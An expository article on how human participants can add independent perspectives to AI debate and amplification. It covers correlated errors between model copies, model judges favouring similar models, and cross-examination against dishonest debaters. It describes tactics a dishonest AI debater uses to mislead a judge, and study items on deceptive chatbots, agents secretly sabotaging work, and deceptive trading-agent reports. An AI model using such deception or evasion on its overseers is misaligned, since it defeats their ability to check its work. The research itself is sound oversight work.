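# Human participants as a source of independent perspectives in debate and amplification

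## Where can a human take part in debate and amplification?

Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate and amplification in 2018 as ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for a person to check unaided. Developers often train AI systems on human judgment by having people demonstrate a task or mark which output is better. This works as long as people can tell good output from bad. They often can't when the output is a transit plan for a whole city or a proof thousands of pages long, and a system that learns from their approval may learn to produce work that only looks right. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight.

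Debate and amplification both give the human supervisor AI help, usually from several copies of one model. These copies tend to overlook the same things. A person might notice what they miss, but her role in the scheme determines whether she can point it out.

### One round of debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game with two AI debaters and a human judge. Both debaters receive a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favour the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each debater to maximise its chance of winning. After training, developers can skip the argument and use the opening answer.

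"AI safety via debate" uses the choice of a holiday destination as an example. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. It follows only one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, but if both debaters choose their strongest moves, that path is evidence about the rest of the tree.

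All this rests on a claim that Irving and colleagues state openly and call empirical: in the debate game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Replace the judge with a quick program H that accepts a statement or rejects it. On her own, the judge can settle a question q only if H(q) gives the answer directly. With one adviser who supplies evidence x, she can settle any question that comes down to whether some x exists for which H(q, x) accepts. Add an opponent who replies with y, and the question becomes

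∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

that is, whether some argument x survives every possible reply y. Each further round adds another quantifier. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the game reaches every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains whatever a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who is limited but never makes a mistake.

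Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with an image classifier as the judge. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to the classifier, which saw only six in total. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and both had to declare their digit in advance. The classifier was right 59.4 percent of the time on six random pixels and 88.9 percent of the time after a debate.

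### One round of amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the person more to do. A person H, given a question Q, thinks of a subquestion that would help, and a copy of the current model X answers it. She then thinks of another, perhaps in light of that answer, and after a fixed number of subquestions she writes her own answer to Q. Christiano and colleagues call the person and the copies working together Amplify^H(X). Developers then train X to produce the team's answer alone and in one step, a process called distillation. The improved X then answers the person's subquestions, and the cycle repeats.

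At the start X answers at random, so the person supplies all the competence. She answers some easy questions without help, and X learns to copy those answers. She can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones that X can answer, and X learns the answers to the harder ones too. The scheme only requires that a person with several copies of X do a little better than one copy alone, even if the team is inefficient.

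Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The person might ask how useful each design is, what each would cost and what could go wrong. Each of those questions splits into others, such as which groups of passengers a design serves badly or what comparable projects cost. The subanswers don't settle how to weigh convenience against cost or which risks are acceptable. The person makes those judgments when combining the subanswers, and Christiano and colleagues hope that X, the model being trained, learns to make them along with everything else.

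Human time is limited, so both schemes use it sparingly. In amplification, a second model, H', learns to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines answers, and then generates the training data. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) notes that the amplification step need not always involve a human. In debate, a model that has learned to predict the judge's verdicts can score most games.

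The first published experiments left people out altogether. A classifier judged the digit debates. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and a hand-written program divided the problems and combined the answers. The model learned the puzzles almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers, while the program handled only 6,000 to 24,000 requests per task. This is good evidence that the training loop is stable, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not test whether people can divide real problems well.

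### Why copies, and what copies miss

Debate uses copies to keep the debaters evenly matched. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that Bob cannot refute, which leaves the judge unprotected. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest running both debaters on the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. This makes the debaters equally capable and allows training by self-play, in which a system always faces an opponent of its own standard. Self-play produced superhuman Go programs. Amplification uses copies of X because X is the assistant available. Christiano and colleagues add that copies are easier to coordinate than human colleagues, since nobody has to manage politics or conflicting preferences.

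The drawback of using copies of one model is that they can share a blind spot, an error or omission that none of them points out because they all have it. Suppose a town library has money for either longer evening hours or a second reading room, and the librarian asks two copies of one model to debate the choice. One argues for evening hours, citing people who work during the day, and the other argues for the reading room, citing crowding on Saturdays. They dispute staff costs and noise, and each catches the other in an exaggeration. Neither mentions that the last bus leaves the library at six, which means most of the people who want evening hours would have no way home.

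The copy arguing for the reading room would probably have won immediately if it had brought up the bus, so it had every incentive to do so. Competition gives a debater a reason to use any flaw it can find, but it exposes only flaws that at least one of the two debaters can see. In the notation above, "every possible reply y" is reduced to every reply the model can come up with. An argument x can survive all of those replies and still be wrong, because the model can't come up with the one that would refute it.

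Two copies of a model on opposite sides look for different things, and a model's output is partly random, so the second copy will often catch what the first one missed. Not everything that one copy misses is therefore a shared blind spot, and the term doesn't imply collusion. Irving and Askell (2019) write in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that debaters who cannot think of the important arguments will give worse answers, and that a close match between the two sides offers some hope only that misleading the judge remains a losing strategy. Matching the debaters guards against deceit but does much less to keep them from missing important arguments.

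Assigning different characters to copies of one model does only a little to make their errors independent. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), an advocate and a domain expert played by one model made strongly correlated errors, although a skeptic sometimes diverged from them. Mixing models from different developers seems to work better, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). A human participant differs from these models more than they differ from each other.

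Amplification has the same weakness in a slightly different place. If the librarian asks a copy how people travel to the library in the evening, the copy will probably mention the bus. But the procedure has no step for finding the bus if she doesn't ask and no copy volunteers it, and X then learns to give the answer that leaves it out.

### Four places for a person

A person can set the question. In the formal model of debate in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), the human asks a question, two systems answer, and the human says nothing more until the verdict. The wording of the question determines what counts as an answer. For example, "Evening hours or a reading room?" leaves out opening on Sundays. In amplification, the person also writes the subquestions at every level, and most of her influence on the content comes through them.

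A human judge can also cross-examine the AI debaters by questioning them while the debate is still running. The basic game in OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) has no step for this. Irving and Askell saw why it might be useful when they tried debates between human experts on a problem in theoretical computer science. In the first debate, a layperson who had little chance to interact misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected a simple mistake. In the next debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout. Rapid questions can also favour the honest debater. In the 2018 paper's informal matches, people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the organisers usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, because a human liar struggles to invent consistent details quickly.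 An AI liar might not, so a judge's success at catching people this way may not carry over to AI debaters.

A third possibility is for the person to answer part of the problem herself, as one subagent among several. In amplification, the person normally coordinates and the copies answer. But Christiano and colleagues' experiments already include "primitive" subquestions, whose correct answers come directly from the data, not from X. Information about the particular case enters the system only through these answers, and a person who knows the bus timetable could supply one. A looser equivalent in debate is Irving and colleagues' suggestion that developers train debaters partly on statements that humans provide.

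Finally, a human can be the judge, the role that researchers have studied most directly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate, to separate the effect of the arguments from what the judges already knew. Its title gives the main result. Judges who started out unsure gained more. Irving and colleagues had worried about the opposite case, in which a judge already believes something false and no argument will change their mind. Amplification has no judge as such, but the person who combines the subanswers does similar work, a comparison that Irving and colleagues also make.

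One person can fill several of these roles. In basic amplification, the same person sets the subquestions and combines the answers. In basic debate, the judge may also have asked the question.

### Deciding and adding

Some roles let a person only choose between the arguments presented, while others let her add a consideration that nobody had offered. The judge in the 2018 debate game can only name the winner, so if both debaters give the same wrong answer, her choice cannot correct it.

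Deciding between arguments is easier for a person than adding new ones, and the case for debate depends on this. Irving and Askell argue that a good enough judge can follow reasoning that she could never have produced herself. In the holiday example, the debaters raise a passport problem that OpenAI says "had not occurred to us", and the human decides. To correct a blind spot the debaters share, the human has to contribute something they lack. She doesn't have to be more capable overall. A librarian who is far behind a model in almost everything can still know when the last bus leaves. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving observes that the debaters have to be better than the judge, but that what "better" means depends on the task.

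A judge who knows about the bus and votes for the reading room without mentioning it has, in a sense, added something, because her verdict is right. But the debaters learn only that one of them lost, not why, so they can't reply that, say, the timetable changed last month. When a judge keeps a consideration to herself, it can affect the verdict without anyone testing it, and so can a prejudice. If she raises it during the exchange, as a question or as an answer to one part of the problem, both debaters can challenge it. That is a strong reason for people to add what they know in the other three places rather than while judging.

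*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) gives a rough indication of how often a better judge would be enough, from a hand-sorted sample of 100 cases in which debate among several AI agents ended in a wrong answer. In 17 percent of them, the correct answer had come up but the final selection step missed it, so a good judge could have picked it. In 65 percent, the agents had reinforced each other's wrong assumptions, and a judge would often have had no correct answer to pick. These agents were working towards a joint answer, so the proportions may well differ in competitive debate. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) similarly found that groups of three agents agreed unanimously on a wrong answer more often after debating than before.

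### Facts, reasoning and values

Irving and Askell list several reasons why people give unreliable answers, including missing knowledge, limited ability to think a problem through, and cognitive and ethical biases. Models' blind spots fall into much the same categories, and a person needs something different to correct each one.

The bus is a missing fact. A person needs only to know about it and realise that it matters. They can then supply it in one sentence, which anyone can check against the timetable.

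Both copies can miss a flaw in reasoning even when they know every relevant fact. Suppose they cite a survey in which most visitors said that the library's present opening hours suited them. The library handed out the survey at its front desk during those hours, so people whom the hours don't suit weren't there to fill it in. Both copies know how the survey was handed out, but neither infers that it left those people out. The person has to notice this mistake herself, which is harder than recalling a timetable. Once she points it out, though, the copies may have no trouble following her, just as judges can follow arguments they didn't think of.

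Disputes about values can't be settled by checking an outside source. Both copies might count every visit equally, while the townspeople care most about children who have nowhere quiet to do their homework. A resident can say so, but there is no timetable to check this against, and another resident may disagree. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used questions of this type, where neither the judge nor the debaters have a true answer to consult. The person who adds a consideration is then also the main evidence that it counts, so it matters a great deal whom the scheme asks.

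## Do people make different mistakes from models?

The library example rests on the assumption that a person notices what the copies miss. Another librarian might have overlooked the last bus, as the models did, or remembered it but made three other mistakes.

A model from a second developer is an alternative to a human participant. It costs far less, and models from different developers make somewhat different mistakes. If the second model catches what the first one misses as well as a person would, there is little reason to pay people to do it. The value of adding people therefore depends partly on how much models differ from one another.

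### Models that fail together

Raw agreement is a poor guide to how alike two models are. If each gets 90 percent of a test right, they will agree on most of it simply because both are usually correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure for multiple-choice questions that removes this effect. They call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. For each question, they take the probabilities that the two models assign to the options and work out how likely the models would be to pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from those probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs. They then calculate c_exp, the agreement to expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy, assuming that each spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. The measure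 is

(c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than their accuracy predicts, and 1 means complete agreement. Suppose two models give the same answer to 90 percent of a set of four-option questions. If each is right 90 percent of the time, they would agree by chance on about 81 percent of the questions, and CAPA is 0.46. If each is right only 60 percent of the time, they would agree by chance on about 41 percent, and CAPA is 0.83.

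Unlike some older measures, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. This matters for debate because two debaters who believe different wrong answers can at least attack each other's answers, and the judge learns that something is in dispute.

Goel and colleagues collected the answers of 130 models to two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning and sorted the models into five bands by accuracy. They compared each model only with models in the same band from other developers. More accurate models made more similar errors. This held within individual subjects, and harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

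In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. Among 71 models answering questions with three wrong options each, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if the models had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. One pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, matched on more than 99 percent of the questions they both missed, although neither company has said that the models are related.

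Kim and colleagues also found that accurate models share more errors, even when they come from different developers. Among the 71 models, sharing a developer was associated with about 2 points more agreement on wrong answers, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with more than 5. But in the larger collection, sharing a developer or architecture mattered more than accuracy. So choosing debaters from different companies probably still helps, but it may help less as the models improve.

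Models may share some of these mistakes simply because certain wrong answers are nearly right, and good models may all choose the same one. People might well choose it too. Kim and colleagues concede that their measure can't identify these cases, and neither can CAPA. Both studies also relied mainly on multiple-choice tests of models that are now at least a year old, and neither examined the arguments models write.

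### Judges that share the mistake

The problem gets worse if the judge is also a model, as it would be in most debates once developers have trained a model to predict the human's verdicts. Kim and colleagues used each developer's most accurate model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

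Goel and colleagues also found that models marking written answers favored models whose errors resembled their own. Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key, and every judge showed this preference, even after adjusting for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51 percent right against 41.

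None of these judges heard a debate, though. If a debater could have thought of a good argument against a mistake the judges shared, it might have changed some of their minds.

Differences in error also matter for training, and therefore for distillation. In twelve pairings, Goel and colleagues trained a large "student" model on the answers of a smaller "supervisor" model. Students gained more on tasks where their errors had differed more from the supervisor's. The supervisor got some items right that the student got wrong even when trained separately on the true answers. When trained on the supervisor's answers instead, students got 42 percent of these items right. This suggests that a weaker source can teach a stronger model something it wouldn't otherwise have learned, provided that the two make different mistakes.

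### How many opinions are ten copies worth?

A formula from survey statistics turns error correlation into a number that is easier to grasp. Suppose n sources estimate the same quantity. Each has an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The average of the n estimates then has an error variance of

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of m fully independent estimates would have an error variance of 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

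m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

When their errors are uncorrelated, n sources are equivalent to n independent estimates, but that number falls to one when the errors are perfectly correlated. For a correlation ρ in between, it approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ as n grows. Ten copies of a model at ρ = 0.9 are equivalent to 10/9.1, or about 1.1, independent estimates, and a million copies to about 1.11.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which makes their nine votes worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and if their errors had been independent, this would be expected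 on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. When Kohli had the models reason step by step before answering, their errors became more alike.

Other panels gave similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models that chose the better of two responses were worth 3.51 votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product descriptions. They were worth 2.6 votes, although the panel outperformed each of its members. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were worth about two.

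These studies disagree about how much using models from different developers reduces shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But Kohli found hardly any difference on the sentence task, and the three most similar pairs of models all came from different companies.

Li and colleagues also took panels of the most accurate models and replaced at most two members of each. The models removed ranked between first and sixth for accuracy, and their replacements ranked fifteenth or lower. The panels became slightly more accurate, because the strong models removed had been repeating each other. This bears on human participants, since a participant can evidently improve a group without being one of its best members.

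Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the panel of nine models. Li and colleagues find that their 32 models reproduce the spread of human opinion about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. Both comparisons favor the humans because they use simulated people, whose answers are drawn separately and at random from the same pool of human answers that serves as the standard. The simulated people therefore can't share a misconception in the way a real group might. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett in which models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did. This is some evidence that people vary more, but it doesn't show much about whose answers are right.

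### Adding one human to ten copies

The formula also gives a rough idea of what a person could add. What follows is an illustration with assumed numbers. Take the ten copies at ρ = 0.9, whose average has an error variance of 0.91, and add one person exactly as skilled as a single copy. Let her errors have a correlation of 0.41 with those of each copy, the figure that Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured between people and models. If her estimate gets the same weight as the copies' average, the error variance of the result is

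(0.91 + 1 + 2 × 0.41) / 4 ≈ 0.68.

The table compares this with other additions. The model from another developer is just as skilled and has a correlation of 0.60 with each copy, a figure also taken from Shi and colleagues.

| Added to the ten copies | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.91 |
| An eleventh copy | 0.91 |
| One human, as one vote in eleven | 0.83 |
| A model from another developer, with half the weight | 0.78 |
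| One human, with half the weight | 0.68 |

A human adds a good deal to a group of ten copies of the same model, whereas an eleventh copy adds almost nothing. But much of the human's contribution is lost if the scheme treats her as one more voter, because the ten near-identical opinions outvote the only different one.

The result depends heavily on the assumed correlation of 0.9. Nobody has established that figure for copies in a debate, and the nearest measurements are lower. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* includes two models that differ only in the random seed of their training, and their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. But these two models were trained separately, whereas copies share every weight. Shi and colleagues drew five answers per question from one small model, and it changed its verdict at least once on 38 percent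 of the questions. Even so, its results on four attempts were a good predictor of whether it was right on the fifth.

Adding a human helps most when the copies' errors are most correlated. If their correlation were 0.6 instead of 0.9, ten copies alone would reduce the error variance to 0.64, and giving the human half the weight would reduce it only to about 0.62. Giving her roughly 28 percent of the weight would reduce it to 0.58.

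The example also applies the correlations of 0.41 and 0.60 to errors of varying size, although they describe right and wrong answers. The formula ignores any bias that all the sources share. If every copy and the human overestimate a cost by 10%, their average will also be 10% too high.

### People and models on the same questions

A fair comparison requires people and models to answer the same items, with an answer key that came from neither of them. Shi and colleagues collected 3,957 such items from eight datasets, all related in some way to overseeing AI. For some items, participants judge whether a chatbot's last message is deceptive or whether an agent is secretly sabotaging its work. For others, they decide whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or which statements about a country's customs are true. Between July and August 2026, 416 people recruited through Prolific,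 an online platform for paid research participants, gave 35,613 judgments. The results here use only the judgments from people who worked without any help from a model, about a third of the total.

Three people answered each item, and their most common answer counted as the human one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview each answered every item five times, and each model's most common answer was used. The humans were right on 62.5 percent of the items and Sonnet on 65.3 percent. With totals that close, how much people can add to Sonnet's answers depends almost entirely on whether the two were right about the same items.

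| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **Humans wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues use "the opportunity" to mean the share of items on which the human is right and the model is wrong (the top right cell). A perfect referee, who always picked the right answer when either side had it, would raise accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3 percent to 78.0. That is an upper limit, because a real referee would sometimes confuse these items with the 15.5 percent on which the model is right and the human is wrong. An earlier study by Xu and colleagues found an opportunity of 8.9 percent on more general tasks.

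The bottom right cell is less encouraging, because it shows that people share many of the models' errors. The humans and Sonnet were both wrong on 22.0 percent of the items. If their errors were independent, that figure would have been 0.375 × 0.347, or 13.0 percent. Independent errors would also have produced an opportunity of 21.7 percent, nine points more than the actual one. The humans were right on only 37 percent of the items that Sonnet missed, against 76 percent of those it got right.

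But people share fewer mistakes with the models than the models share with each other. On the 3,163 items that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing, the error correlation was 0.41 between humans and models and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. For pairs of roughly equal skill, the earlier formula gives about 1.4 independent opinions for a human and a model and 1.25 for the two models. Sonnet alone scored 67.0 percent on the test items. The perfect referee would reach 74.9 percent when choosing between Sonnet's and Gemini's answers, and 79.1 percent when choosing between Sonnet's and the humans'. The humans corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although they were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall. Every dataset also contained items that the humans got right and both models got wrong.

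This is the best evidence so far that a person offers something a second company's model doesn't. However, it comes from a single set of items, and correlations don't carry over well from one set to another. Kohli's models had a mean correlation of 0.39 with each other, slightly below the 0.41 between humans and models here, but that doesn't show they were more diverse than a mixed group of models and people. The 0.41 and 0.60 can be compared because they come from the same items.

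### How far the numbers can be trusted

Shi and colleagues wanted tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so they accepted a dataset only if a trial model scored below 70 percent on it. They rejected a dataset about hidden flaws in computer code because the model got 95.8 percent right, which left at most 4.2 percent of the answers for a person to correct. The opportunity of 12.7 percent therefore applies to tasks on which current models struggle, and is weak evidence of how often people could correct a model in ordinary use.

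Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. The selection rules called for keys that were at least 90 percent accurate, so up to 10 percent of the labels could be wrong. When the key is wrong and both the human and the model give the true answer, the table counts both as wrong. Shi and colleagues found a case like this when they read one of the sabotage transcripts. The key implied that nothing suspicious had happened, but the transcript contained the data theft that the model had described.

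The participants may also have used the same sources as the models. Sonnet and Gemini could search the web on two of the datasets, and only one dataset's instructions clearly forbade participants from using outside help. A participant and a model that relied on the same mistaken web page would make the same mistake. If some participants asked a chatbot, their answers would also look more like a model's. Nobody knows how many participants searched the web or asked a chatbot.

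Bad labels and borrowed answers would both make people look more like models than they are, while lucky guesses would make them look less like models. On yes-or-no questions, someone who tosses a coin will be right on about half of the items a model gets wrong, and their errors will be uncorrelated with the model's, so they would count as highly independent by these measures. A low correlation is therefore useful only alongside reasonable accuracy. Even then, some of the items that people get right and the model gets wrong will be lucky guesses that no one could defend in a debate.

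On the test questions about deceptive messages, the humans and Sonnet were each right about 47 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. The humans were right and Sonnet wrong on about 15 percent of the questions. With random guessing in place of the humans' answers, that figure would have been nearly 27 percent. So when Sonnet misjudged a message, people tended to misjudge it too, which on a yes-or-no question means giving the same wrong answer.

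The "human" in Shi and colleagues' study is also a vote of three people, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes. On a set of factual questions that required searching, single participants were right 71 percent of the time and groups of three 80 percent, so we shouldn't expect the group's accuracy from a scheme that uses one person. The participants were crowdworkers paid 15 dollars for an estimated hour, and most had no special reason to know the subject. Specialists might correct more of the models' errors, or different ones, but they might also have learned from the same textbooks as the models.

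Finally, Sonnet and Gemini are different models. Two copies of Sonnet would presumably share more errors than Sonnet and Gemini do, which would make a human look better by comparison. Shi and colleagues didn't measure that, so 0.60 is at best a guess at the lower end of the range for copies.

### Where people and models part ways

The disagreements between Sonnet and the humans don't fall at random, as they more or less would if luck explained most of the opportunity. In one group of items, a trading agent receives inside information and then reports to its manager, and the task is to judge whether the report is deceptive. Sonnet suspected deception more often than the humans did, and was usually wrong when they disagreed. Of the reports that the humans judged correctly, Sonnet called 31 honest ones deceptive and missed no deceptive ones. Of those that Sonnet judged correctly, the humans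 called only two honest ones deceptive and missed four deceptive ones.

With the household robot, by contrast, the humans were more cautious than Sonnet when the instructions named specific objects and actions. They correctly refused 48 dangerous tasks that Sonnet would have allowed, while Sonnet correctly refused two that they allowed. They also refused 15 harmless tasks that Sonnet rightly accepted. The pattern was weaker with Gemini, which would have allowed 20 dangerous tasks that the humans refused, and correctly refused eight that the humans allowed. Some of the apparent difference between people and models is therefore a difference between people and Sonnet.

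These differences are systematic, but they seem to reflect a different threshold for saying yes more than special insight. A developer who knows that a model is too quick to suspect deception can tell it or train it to be less suspicious, without asking a person about each report. The questions about customs are an even clearer example. Participants had to mark each of several statements as true or false, and exactly one was true in more than nine out of ten questions. Among the questions where Sonnet and the humans disagreed, the humans were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 when Sonnet marked several statements as true. When Sonnet marked only one, it was right 133 times and the humans 20. Telling Sonnet that usually only one statement is true might let it answer many of those 96 questions correctly without human participants.

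A missing fact like the last bus is harder to replace in this way, because no general instruction would supply it. Shi and colleagues' items could hardly test for such facts, because each gave people and models the same description of the case and none depended on a participant having lived in the town. Participants also gave only an answer and a confidence rating, without reasons. The 12.7 percent therefore counts correct verdicts whether or not the person had noticed something the model overlooked.

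## What can a human add by setting the question and cross-examining the debaters?

Shi and colleagues gave their participants a prewritten question and asked for a verdict. In a debate, a person can also write the question and ask the debaters more questions as they argue. The librarian could bring up the last bus either way, for example by asking both copies how someone who stayed until eight would get home.

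Samuel Bowman's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a research agenda, human-moderated AI-AI debate, that gives a person this kind of role. Bowman wants any answer people rely on to rest on reasons that a human has fully understood, so that she uses the model as a tool and takes little on trust. The moderator depends heavily on her questions, but in experiments so far, judges' questions have helped less than one might expect, partly because the judges knew nothing about the subject.

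### Who decides what the question means?

Suppose the librarian asks, "Which would serve the town better, longer evening hours or a second reading room?" One copy might take "better" to mean more visits, while the other takes it to mean more help for people who have nowhere else to go. They could argue at length without disagreeing about any facts. The librarian can settle this by saying what she meant, and neither copy can overrule her, because it is her question. She can do this even if she is no more accurate than the models and makes the same mistakes they do.

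Most experiments obscure what a human adds by setting the question, because the questions come from a dataset with an answer key. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) rewarded judges for choosing the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct. When a question was ambiguous, the debaters and the judge had to work out what the writer had probably meant, and sometimes what mistake the writer had made. The researchers point out that a system answering real users would have no such key. The right reading would depend on the user's situation, values and reasons for asking, which the debaters would have to find in a user profile, guess from hints or ask about. They suggest that debaters might need to question the user before committing to an answer, which the basic debate game doesn't allow.

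Letting the debaters ask questions is also risky. If one asks, "Do you mean the option that brings in the most visitors?" and the librarian agrees without thinking, she has accepted a definition that may favor one side, even though the question sounded like a request for information. Michael and colleagues warn that debaters could manipulate a judge into reading the question in a way that leads to an answer against her own interests. The librarian could protect herself a little by writing down what she means before she hears from either debater.

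A team at OpenAI needed a rule for settling such disputes when it ran debates between people in late 2019, reported in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020). Under the rule, given in a comment beneath the report, apparently by someone on the team, a question means whatever its writer would have said it meant when she wrote it. The commenter is fairly comfortable with this rule for questions that debaters write during the debate, but less sure about the question that starts it. Developers can save a copy of a model when it writes something and consult that copy later, but they can't copy the librarian, which makes the rule harder to apply to her question. She may change her mind as she listens, or may never have considered whether she meant visits or need.

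People also write ambiguous questions without noticing. Barnes and colleagues wanted physics puzzles with one clearly correct answer, but several that looked promising turned out not to have one. The team discovered this only while constructing arguments for the wrong answer, when they found that the puzzle left something out and a reasonable person could defend the other side. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, after each debate the debaters rated how correct the official answer was. They rated it completely arguable 10 percent of the time and lower still 3 percent of the time, even though the experiment used only questions for which everyone who had read the story without a time limit chose the official answer. A debate can therefore test the human's question as well as the models' answers, provided the human is allowed to rewrite the question.

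Some evidence suggests that people can write questions that expose errors, at least other people's errors. The questions in this experiment came from QuALITY, a dataset for testing how well readers understand long texts. Crowdworkers read a whole story and wrote questions about it, and were encouraged to make the wrong options tempting. Michael and colleagues then kept only the questions that most annotators got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that all annotators got right with unlimited time.

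A question that exposes a blind spot shared by two copies of a model would be harder to write. QuALITY could test its questions on readers and use an answer key to see which ones caught mistakes. A librarian who doesn't know the answer can't sort her questions this way. She has to suspect where the copies might go wrong, or happen to know something relevant to the answer.

### When a debater asks the questions

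Barnes and colleagues started with free-form debates. An honest debater defended the correct answer to a physics puzzle, a dishonest debater defended a wrong one, and the judge didn't know the physics. One puzzle was whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

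The researchers thought judges might need more interaction with the debaters, so they recruited better judges and let them take part. Even very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer. The dishonest debater could ignore an awkward question, pretend not to understand it or reply with another question. Judges also found it hard to keep track of which objections a debater had answered. Sometimes the dishonest debater divided the problem up in a misleading way and then made only true claims within that framework, which left the honest debater attacking the framework instead of presenting a better one.

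The team responded by forcing debates to narrow. The debaters argued about one disputed claim, then about one disputed part of it, and so on, until the judge could decide the whole debate on a small, specific point. But this made it easier to exploit ambiguity. Suppose the copy that favors evening hours makes two claims:

- The library can afford longer evening hours.
- Longer evening hours would let people visit after work, whichever day they are free.

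The debater uses "longer evening hours" to mean Thursdays only when the opponent challenges the cost, and every weekday when the opponent challenges the benefit. The claims about cost and benefit are each true on one reading, but no reading makes both true.

When a debater uses an ambiguous term, the opponent could ask which meaning is intended. That became much harder when a debater had only 250 characters for an argument and the judge didn't know the subject. In one physics debate, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, its displacement doesn't increase. If it means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't show that the water spills over. The honest debater could try to explain this switch in meaning to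 the judge, but the explanation was hard to follow and didn't work reliably.

As a solution, Barnes and colleagues proposed letting a debater cross-examine an earlier copy of the opponent. The debater picks something the opponent has written and asks a question about it in at most 200 characters. The copy that answers is the opponent as it was immediately after writing that text, so it has no information about what came later. The debater can ask the question several times, perhaps ten, and choose one exchange to show the judge.

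In the library debate, the opponent would ask the earlier copy how many evenings "longer evening hours" covers. The copy doesn't know whether the opponent will attack the cost or the benefit. If it answers "one", the opponent attacks the benefit, and if it answers "five", the opponent attacks the cost. If different copies give conflicting answers or refuse to answer, the opponent can show the judge. Barnes and colleagues concede that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method. The judge doesn't see the questioning, so it takes none of her time until a debater quotes an answer.

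In the formal model of debate, cross-examination extends the game from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class of problems whose solutions can be exponentially long but can be checked by a computer in exponential time. To see why, suppose a dishonest debater gives the wrong final state for a computation of 2^n steps. The honest debater asks for the state halfway through. At least one half must contain an error, so the honest debater picks that half and divides it again. After n divisions only one step is left, and the judge can check it.

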